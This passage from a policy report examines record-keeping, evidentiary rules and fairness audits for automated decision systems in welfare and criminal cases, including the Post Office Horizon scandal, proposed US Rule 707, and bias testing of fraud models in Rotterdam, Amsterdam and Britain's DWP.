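It would make more sense for agencies to set retention periods by how long somebody can still use a decision than by type of file, as they tend to do now. An agency that can accuse people over something six years old, as Michigan's did, should keep the records the accused would need to defend themselves for at least six years. The period should also restart if the agency uses the decision again. If it suspends a benefit in 2026 and cites the suspension in 2029 to justify a penalty, the retention period for the 2026 record should restart in 2029.

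Canada's privacy regulations require federal bodies to keep personal information for at least two years after they last use it to make a decision about someone. In the United States, federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules approved by the national archivist. One schedule lets them discard "intermediary" records, which staff use to produce a later record, unless those records provide evidence of decision-making. The schedule should therefore not cover ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants, although Fox called them an "intermediary step".

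Once an agency expects a lawsuit, it has to suspend automatic deletion. If it doesn't and records are lost, a US federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the agency only if the agency meant to deprive its opponent of them. Careless deletion therefore has milder legal consequences than deliberate deletion, although the claimant can't see the record in either case.

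Canada's immigration department deleted records that might have shown how its officers worked. In 2018 it introduced Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays many visa applications in rows and provides standard wording for refusals. Officers could write working notes in the spreadsheet, but the department kept only what they transferred to its main case system. When an applicant challenges a refusal in the Federal Court, the department must produce the relevant documents in its possession or control, but this doesn't cover spreadsheets it has deleted.

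In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit objected to the use of Chinook. The judge, Henry Brown, answered that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to assess its reasonableness "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He said that doing otherwise would put process above substance. Brown also accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's material, although the department says Chinook contains no AI. Such a point is hard to settle once the working file is gone.

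Brown's approach works when the reasons are visibly poor, because Canadian courts overturn refusals that don't address important evidence. It doesn't help an applicant whose refusal reads well but whose officer never opened the application. A saved spreadsheet might show that the officer had pasted the same paragraph into 60 refusals that morning. The department could have kept the notes and restricted access to protect applicants' privacy.

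Often a vendor holds the records. The agency's contract should require the vendor to:

- give the agency its logs in a format it can read without the vendor's software
- keep them for the agency's retention period
- retrieve them for a claimant or a court at no extra charge
- report known faults and identify the cases they may have affected
- hand everything over when the contract ends

The price of retrieval looks like a minor commercial detail, but if each request costs money, staff will make fewer of them.

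### Getting a model's output into court

A court reviewing an agency's decision usually wants the record to learn why the agency acted. A prosecutor may want to use the same record to prove that someone committed fraud, and then it has to satisfy the rules of evidence. In US federal trials, a model's output raises four questions:

| Question | Federal rule | What the record has to supply |
|---|---|---|
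| Did the system really produce this? | 902(13) | A certificate from a qualified person about how the system works |
| Is this an exact copy? | 902(14) | A certificate, normally stating that the copy's hash matches the original's |
| Does it repeat what someone said outside court? | 801–803 | The person or program behind each statement |
| Is the conclusion reliable? | 702 | The data, the method, its test results and how it applies to this case |

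Benefit hearings usually follow looser rules, so a hearing officer may accept a score that a trial judge would exclude.

*Authentication* means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since 2017, let a party do this with a written certificate instead of a witness, as long as it gives the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material. The certificate must still contain enough information to authenticate the item. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a memorandum describing *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in which prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had captured from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. Their certificate stated only that the files came from an "electronic storage medium" containing data that police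 had collected.

The defence's experts argued that someone had changed the data several times and that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further evidence that they were accurate. A matching hash could have shown only that the prosecutors had copied the storage medium correctly. The prosecutors needed to show where the messages had come from and what had happened to them before they reached that medium.

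The same limit applies to documents that claimants send in. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) includes minutes in which a Justice Department official warns that people seeking disability or veterans' benefits may use AI, or just a word processor, to create false reports. A hash can prove that the agency has not altered a medical report since it arrived, but the report may have been forged before then.

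The rule against *hearsay* generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said outside court in order to prove that it is true. Because the rule covers statements by a person, US courts have generally held that it does not apply to what a machine produces by itself. A decision record contains both human statements and machine output: in Novak's record, the score of 0.83 came from a model, "a second adult lives at this address" came from an electricity company, and the reasons came from Officer 27. Lawyers can deal with each properly only if the record keeps them separate.

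Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the expert's testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on a model has to show this for the model too. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember his prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. When the court repeated a question to Copilot, it got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable. A saved prompt would have let the court examine what the expert had asked, though it would not have been enough to make Copilot reliable.

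### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers a model only when an expert relies on it. If a police officer types a question into a program and reads the answer to the jury, the rule may not apply, because she isn't giving an expert opinion of her own. The other side would then have to challenge the answer under the authentication requirements, which are much easier to meet than Rule 702's.

The committee's memorandum gives *United States v. Gafford* (2025) as an example. A woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail posted herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to a mail carrier's home. An appeals court accepted her evidence although she couldn't explain how the AirTag worked. The memorandum treats this as a warning, but it is a weak one because she had tested the device by posting it to her brother. A location is also easy to check, unlike a model's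 inference that a claimant is probably lying.

The committee responded by drafting Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's account, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Furman reports that of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

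Supporters of the rule argue that a model's conclusion resembles an expert's. According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*, the college endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and so should meet the same standard. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone, which may not need an expert, from a tool that performs an expert's task by analysing the copy to infer who knows whom.

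Critics doubted there was a problem to solve. The Department of Justice argued that judges could already demand an expert where they needed one. One witness had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none by January 2026 (U.S. Courts, 2026). But reported cases are a poor measure of how often this happens. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so no judge rules on the evidence that persuaded them to.

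The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but raised a different objection. It argued that the wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because a party might see the rule as permission to replace an expert, whom the other side can cross-examine, with a printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, because the published rule would have added a test where there may currently be none.

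On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule but continued working on a new draft, which differs in four ways:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | The product of artificial intelligence |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to establish reliability |
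| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |
| Facts a judge can accept without proof | Covered | Exempt |

In exceptional circumstances, the redraft would let a judge accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its results, a judge should usually exclude its output unless an expert can show how the model was trained and that its error rate is low.

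The redraft's explanatory note would also make record-keeping part of the test. Judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators can access it. An agency that followed the recommendations for saving releases and prompts would already have most of the answers.

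The expert could persuade the judge before the trial, perhaps in writing, and the prosecution could then present the output to the jury without her. The note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes. The committee considered another version that also required an expert at the trial. That version would be better for criminal cases, because a general warning does not tell jurors what is wrong with a particular model, and the defence can't question the output as it could question an expert.

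Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Treating AI statements as hearsay would exclude that testimony unless an exception applied. By contrast, Furman's report says hearsay law fits badly because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Judges could easily apply Bellin's proposal to a chatbot's statements, but it might be too lenient with an agency's own model, because one exception admits routine business records and a benefit agency produces scores every day.

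The proposed rule has since stalled. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to hear from technical experts and litigators. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project and reports disagreement over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI. For now, a defendant who wants to exclude a model's output has to persuade the judge under existing rules, which were written for people and simpler machines.

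### What a defendant may learn about a face search

Rule 707 would not help a defendant when the police use a model only to find him and prosecutors never show its output to the jury. He then depends on the rules about what the prosecution must disclose.

After an armed robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in 2019, state analysts ran a facial recognition search for the robber and found no match. Detectives sent the security footage to the New York City police, whose analyst chose a frame, ran another search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked out Arteaga's photo. His lawyers asked for details of the search, and the trial judge denied the request.

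In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision. It held that Arteaga needed the information to test the search's reliability, challenge the investigation and suggest that someone else was guilty. The details his lawyers had asked for included:

- the software's name and error rates
- the original image and any edits the analyst made to it
- the other possible matches, with their ranks and scores
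- the database the analyst searched
- the analyst's qualifications and report

The other matches may be the most valuable item. A face search usually returns a list of similar people, and an analyst picks one. If the software had ranked seven people above Arteaga, his lawyers would want to know why the analyst passed over them and whether detectives investigated any of them. These questions matter even though witnesses identified him, because a search for similar faces tends to put an innocent lookalike in front of a witness.

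Police therefore have to save the whole list when they run the search, since the database and software may have changed by the time a lawyer asks for it. A force that asks another to search on its behalf should obtain these records along with the name. Police may also have to answer for the search itself. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, another case in the evidence committee's memorandum, St. Louis police arrested and jailed a man largely because of a wrong match, and he sued the department. In 2025 a judge let him proceed with his claim that it had failed to train its officers to use the software.

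### The Post Office's unused audit trail

Britain's Post Office had a protected audit trail and still prosecuted hundreds of innocent people. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed a shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015, the authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself.

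Horizon copied each branch's transactions to a separate audit store. When Fujitsu retrieved them, it could look for gaps in their numbering and check digital seals that worked much like hashes. But the Post Office had to request this data, and under its contract it had to pay more for requests beyond a yearly limit (720 at one stage). In *Hamilton v. Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions and found no indication in many of the cases that anyone had obtained the audit data. It quashed 39, holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions an abuse of the court's process.

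In October 2012, Horizon lost its connection at the post office in Lepton, Yorkshire, while a customer was paying a £76.09 phone bill, and automatically reversed the payment. The data that Post Office staff normally used made it look as though the subpostmaster had reversed it. Fujitsu's underlying logs showed that the system had, but even the spreadsheet Fujitsu usually prepared from those logs might not have made this clear. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, warned in 2013 that people could misinterpret the same data in prosecutions. A log needs a field that distinguishes a person's actions from the software's, and every extract from the log has to include that field.

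The audit store's seals also could not show who had entered a transaction. Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and these would have had valid seals. In the older version of Horizon, they could look as if someone at the branch had entered them.

Courts rarely pressed for the audit data because English law presumed that the computer was right. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed it. Judges returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

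The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to overcome it, and in these cases Fujitsu and the Post Office had that evidence. Subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's log of known errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Days earlier, the Post Office's legal department had received a note about a fault that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody gave it to her lawyers. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

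In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, but it did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, asking whether to treat software-generated evidence differently from material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The call closed that April without changing the law.

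Restoring the rule that applied before 2000 would not be enough. In *R v. Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a store detective to satisfy that rule by testifying that the shop's tills had been working. The American committee worries about witnesses like her, who are familiar with a machine's output but not with how it could fail.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, made a better proposal to the ministry in 2020. Under it, a party relying on evidence from a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors, its security and audit reports, and how its owner managed changes. If the disclosures gave reason to doubt the system, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. The process would take little time for a reliable system with good records. In Misra's case,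 the prosecution would have had to disclose the error log before asking a jury to trust the balance.

The American redraft might not have helped her. Horizon added up transactions and made no predictions, so a rule limited to artificial intelligence would probably not cover it. Such a rule would not clearly cover the division by 26 used to calculate Robodebt's debts either. A rule about computer evidence should depend on whether the output is in dispute and who has the information to check it, whatever software produced it.

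## Auditing the system from its records

British courts tried the subpostmasters one at a time. Each jury saw the shortfall at one branch, and only someone comparing hundreds of branches could have noticed how many previously honest people had the same problem. Similarly, Gilman argues that individual benefits hearings are vital but cannot deal with errors that an automated system makes on a large scale. To find those errors, an auditor has to analyze the agency's decision records together. The auditor can then also check whether the model errs more often against one group, which is impossible to tell from a single file.

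### Rates for each group

The invented agency's original model flagged 5,000 of 100,000 households. Dividing them into two groups gives these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Overpaid | 400 | 1,600 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Flagged correctly | 240 | 760 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,360 | 2,640 |
| *Flag rate* (share of households flagged) | 8% | 4.3% |
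| *Hit rate* (share of flags that are correct) | 15% | 22% |
| *False positive rate* (share of correctly paid households flagged) | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| *Miss rate* (share of overpaid households not flagged) | 40% | 53% |

The agency has overpaid 2% of households in each group, so different overpayment rates cannot explain why the model flags group A almost twice as often. A correctly paid household in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. An officer checking 20 flags from each group would probably not notice this, because she would find three correct flags in group A and four or five in group B.

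### Checking households the model did not flag

After investigating every flag, the agency knows both hit rates. It cannot calculate the false positive rates from those cases alone, because it does not know how many households it has paid correctly. It has not investigated the 95,000 unflagged households, some of which have also been overpaid.

The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged households. A sample of 1,000 would include about 10 that were overpaid, which suggests that the model missed about 950 in total. But another sample of 1,000 might easily include five or 17, so the number missed is very roughly between 400 and 1,600.

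This uncertainty affects the miss rate much more than the false positive rate. The model's overall miss rate would be 29% if it missed 400 households and 62% if it missed 1,600. Its overall false positive rate would be about 4.1% either way, because both numbers are small compared with the total of 98,000. Where errors are common, the number missed affects both rates.

The agency would learn almost nothing about group A from the same sample. Only about 190 of the 1,000 households would belong to it, and perhaps two of those would have been overpaid. To find about ten overpaid households in group A, the agency would have to check some 1,150 of the group's unflagged households. These checks would burden families who have done nothing to attract attention, so officers should first use information the agency already has, and contact the family only if something is unclear.

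Officers also have to examine the random cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If they spend a day on each flagged case and ten minutes on each random one, they will find more errors among the flagged cases even if the model is useless.

### Appeals and new versions

Successful appeals are a poor measure of which group suffers more errors. Suspending every flagged household would wrongly suspend some that were paid correctly, and the agency might lose every appeal those households bring. If 5% of them appeal in group A and 20% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B can read the notice easily, the agency will lose 68 appeals from group A and 528 from group B. Group B would then appear to suffer about twice as many errors per household as group A, when the reverse is true. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people in each group could have appealed, as well as how many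 won.

Totals can also hide the effect of a new version of the model. If a new version raises the number of flags in group A from 1,600 to 2,100 and lowers the number in group B from 3,400 to 2,900, the agency will still see 5,000 flags. Comparing each group before and after would reveal the change but not its cause, since the applicants may also have changed. Running the old and new versions on the same cases shows whether the model contributed to the change, which is another reason to keep old versions.

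### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model scored people using 315 pieces of information, including their age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average, sometimes by searching their homes.

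Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model itself. The city refused to hand over the training data, but had accidentally left it in the source code of a web page of charts. The journalists then ran two kinds of test:

- **Comparing real groups:** they calculated what share of parents, for example, scored high enough for an investigation, and compared it with the share of other people.
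- **Changing one fact:** they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both.

In the first test, parents were 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data as a whole. In the second, making everyone the parent of one child made high scores only 1.09 times as common, so most of the gap came from other facts that tend to go with having children. Marking everyone as a woman made a high score 1.25 times as likely as marking everyone as a man did. Marking everyone as having poor Dutch made it 2.22 times as likely as marking everyone as having good Dutch did.

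The two tests can give opposite results. When the journalists used artificial data resembling the real data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women in the first test, but being a woman raised a person's score in the second. An auditor needs the first test to see which group is flagged more often, and the second to see whether the characteristic itself affects the score.

Neither test could show whether the model was wrong more often about women or people with poor Dutch. The journalists needed the results of past investigations to check this, but the city withheld them on privacy grounds. The audit therefore covers flag rates but not hit rates or false positive rates.

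The city's records help explain why the model performed badly. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than anything else, and young people scored higher. The city had also mixed cases from random checks with cases from anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, and the journalists could not tell them apart. If each record had included the reason the city selected that person, an auditor could have used the random cases to estimate error rates.

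Rotterdam's code included a script that tested whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove. According to an account republished by the Pulitzer Center, the pause in 2021 followed criticism from outside auditors, who found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. An agency should block the release of a model until someone has run a fairness test and saved the result.

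### Amsterdam's choice of measure

Amsterdam did run its tests, and they show why an auditor has to state which measure of fairness she is using. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of all applications wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
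| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. When the rates differ this much, no useful but imperfect model can score equally for both groups on every measure.

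Suppose, as a simpler example, that an agency has overpaid 10% of one group and 2% of another, with 10,000 households in each. In both groups, its model catches half of the overpaid households and wrongly flags 4% of the others. In the first group, 500 of 860 flags are correct (58%), and in the second, 100 of 492 (20%). The hit rates differ widely even though the false positive rates are the same, because the groups were overpaid at different rates. The agency in the earlier example cannot defend its treatment of group A this way, because it overpaid the same share of both groups.

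Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, and critics can dispute it because the city wrote it down. To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to Western applicants in the same position. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

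The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Some of this reversal may have been chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Differences of that size are common in samples this small, even when a model treats both groups alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But the pilot had also led to more investigations instead of fewer, so the city had little to gain from continuing. It ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000.

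The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Ending the pilot was sensible, but it returned Amsterdam to a process with the same kind of bias and did not help the women whom caseworkers were wrongly flagging. An audit should therefore compare a model with whatever would replace it.

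An audit also finds disparities only among the groups it examines. The city had not looked at parents, but Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants, and that the attempt to correct the bias by nationality had made this disparity worse.

### What Britain's benefits department published

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for *advances*, which are early payments to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. An employee reviews each request that the model classifies as high-risk and decides whether to pay.

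The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was slow to publish its fairness tests. It told Parliament that its screening had found no areas of concern and promised the results for summer 2024, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, complains that the annual report then stated only that the results presented no immediate concerns. The charity later obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department also went to court to keep details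 of the model's data risks secret.

After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department published DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often the referral was correct, meaning that an employee refused to pay:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
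|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

DWP regards a result as good if both figures are above one or both are below it. The result for couples passes this test, although the model seems to refer far too many of them. It referred couples almost as often as single people (0.83), but a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct (0.24). For each request, it therefore found only about a fifth as much fraud among couples (0.83 × 0.24). The test cannot detect this because it doesn't take into account how far each figure is from one.

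The model referred requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as often as those from UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about as often for both groups. The share of requests wrongly referred was therefore also more than twice as high for non-UK nationals. Comparing only how often referrals were correct would miss this disparity.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, and kept using the model while planning to retrain it. Employees see neither the risk score nor whether the model sent them the case, and the sample they receive includes some requests it rated as low-risk, so their decisions are a fairer test of the model than if they knew its answer. But if an employee wrongly refuses a genuine claimant, the analysis counts that mistake as a success for the model. The median delay for a high-risk request that an employee approved was one day, which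 is much milder than a home search, although the median does not show how long the longest delays were.

The model's measured savings are smaller than DWP's confidence in it suggests. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees rejected. Big Brother Watch says the model scores almost a million requests a year, so if that figure is typical, about one in 400 led to a rejection. DWP argues that its wider controls have prevented much more fraud indirectly. It estimates fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million a year. The range is so wide partly because DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the total, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers.

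In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply may be literally true, since an employee reviews each request first. But 15 months earlier DWP had published ratios for age, which it could at least have updated.

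A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, can find underpayments as well as overpayments, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. From the start of the test, DWP should also review some claims chosen at random, without telling staff which claims the model chose. For each group, it should count underpayments, overpayments and correct claims, along with the documents it demanded and any payments it stopped. If it records only the fraud that staff find, it will not be able to work out the burden the reviews placed on everyone else.

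### Nationality as a risk factor

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. One method the authority used to choose whom to investigate was a machine learning model that considered whether a parent was a Dutch national, though Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role remains unclear.

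A foreign passport is not evidence that a parent has lied about childcare. Using it to choose which households to check can also create the statistics that seem to justify that choice. Suppose two groups of 10,000 households each include 200 that have been overpaid. An agency checks 1,000 households at random in the first group and 200 in the second, and finds 20 overpayments in the first and four in the second. If a model's training data treats every unchecked household as correctly paid, the model will rate the first group as five times as risky. The agency will then send more officers to that group, and they will find more overpayments.

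Agencies should therefore keep nationality out of the score, but this does not make a model fair. Smart Check did not use nationality, but its first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Rotterdam's model had about 20 language variables, which can reveal much the same information as nationality.

IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) shows the danger of checking only a model's inputs. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens living in Britain, investigated whether the advances model discriminated by nationality. IMA staff saw classified information from DWP and were assured that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. The IMA concluded that the model did not put the citizens it protects at increased risk of disadvantage. It may be right, since DWP's figure of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals,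 including many the IMA does not represent, but outsiders cannot check this without separate figures for European citizens.

### Holding the sensitive data an audit needs

An agency cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity, religion and health, partly because governments have misused it. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such information to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and only when other data would not be enough.

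DWP also lacked enough data to examine any legally protected characteristic except age. It asks claimants optional equality questions, and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answer. Too few of the people the model had rated as high-risk answered. The threshold is sensible, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. However, if the department does nothing to raise the response rate, its audits of these characteristics will keep leaving out people who distrust it too much to answer.

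It would be better to keep data on claimants' groups away from the officials who decide cases. A national statistics office could hold the data, match them to the decision records using a random identifier, and give the auditor only totals. If it has no data on some groups, it could survey a random sample of claimants, offering to ask the questions by phone and explaining that the answers cannot affect their benefit.

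Amsterdam used a similar arrangement with Lighthouse Reports. The city ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share, and returned tables for eight characteristics at three stages of the project. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, some of which differed from those in its published report by more than rounding could explain. A statistics office would have less reason than the city to adjust the results, and it should save the code and the exact data so that it can reproduce them.

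### Who should do the audit

An agency should monitor its own model every month, since it has the data and can act quickly, but it should not be the only judge of the results. DWP, for example, chose the test that couples passed and also decided that the remaining disparities were acceptable. Journalists are more independent, but Lighthouse Reports got its best material from Rotterdam partly by accident, and Amsterdam was unusual in helping. The IMA had access but could not publish what it saw.

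A national audit office is probably the best outside auditor, if the law lets it see every record, choose its own random sample and publish rates by group. Agencies may object that fraudsters could learn from the results. This is a good reason to hide the exact inputs and thresholds, but a weak reason to hide flag rates by age or nationality. DWP published some of these rates in 2025 and kept the model running.

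The audit should also cover more than flags. In *Compliance Is Not Protection*, Okwei (2026) proposes civil rights audits of US benefit systems before and after use. These would compare delays, denials and appeals between groups, and check whether a system has added to people's paperwork. Gilman finds that US discrimination law generally provides a remedy only for intentional bias, so a disparity may not be enough to win a lawsuit, but the agency can still correct it without waiting for a court.

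Testing beforehand is not enough. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's early tests, which had no consequences for applicants, revealed a bias before it could hurt anyone, but they did not predict the opposite bias in the pilot.

### Finding and repaying everyone affected

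Once an agency knows of an error, it has to find the affected people who never complained. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave its staff incorrect guidance on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for carers. Its permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, told a committee that DWP now had the money to review those cases, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In February 2026, the Public Accounts Committee promised to keep examining how DWP resolved the cases of carers it had wrongly pursued for debts (Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* (2026)). If each decision record identifies which version of the guidance the official applied, staff can search for the affected cases.

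The invented agency could use its records to repair the damage from the old electricity file that led to Irena Novak's suspension:

1. It stops using the file, and stops collecting any debts based on it.
2. It searches for every decision that cites an entry more than a year old, including decisions by earlier versions of the model.
3. It separates households whose records list no other reason for the decision from those whose records do. An official reads the second set.
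4. It repays the first set with interest, without asking them to apply.
5. It writes to everyone else who had such an entry and withdrew a claim or accepted a debt after hearing from the agency, because there may be no adverse decision to find.
6. It tells every organisation that received the wrong information, and asks what they did with it.
7. It publishes how many people it identified, reached and repaid, and how many it could not find.

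Checking whether each household was entitled to the money before repaying it can cost more than the mistaken repayments it would prevent. Suppose the agency finds 900 households that each lost €820, and 10% of them were not entitled to it. Repaying everyone would waste €73,800. Checking everyone first, at €150 per household, would cost €135,000 and make 810 entitled households wait. Where the agency has lost the record, it should repay the household unless it can produce other evidence for its decision, so that it does not benefit from its own poor record-keeping.

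Repaying the benefit may not be enough, because a family evicted for unpaid rent has lost much more than €820. The agency also needs a simple way for people to claim for such losses.

A disparity between groups is harder to put right because nobody can trace it to particular people. If the invented agency's false positive rate for group A had matched the rate for group B, its model would have flagged about 660 correctly paid households in group A instead of 1,360. The other 700 or so flags result from the disparity, but nobody can tell from the records which households received them. The agency should therefore repay every correctly paid household in both groups that lost money because of a flag, and fix the model before it flags anyone else.
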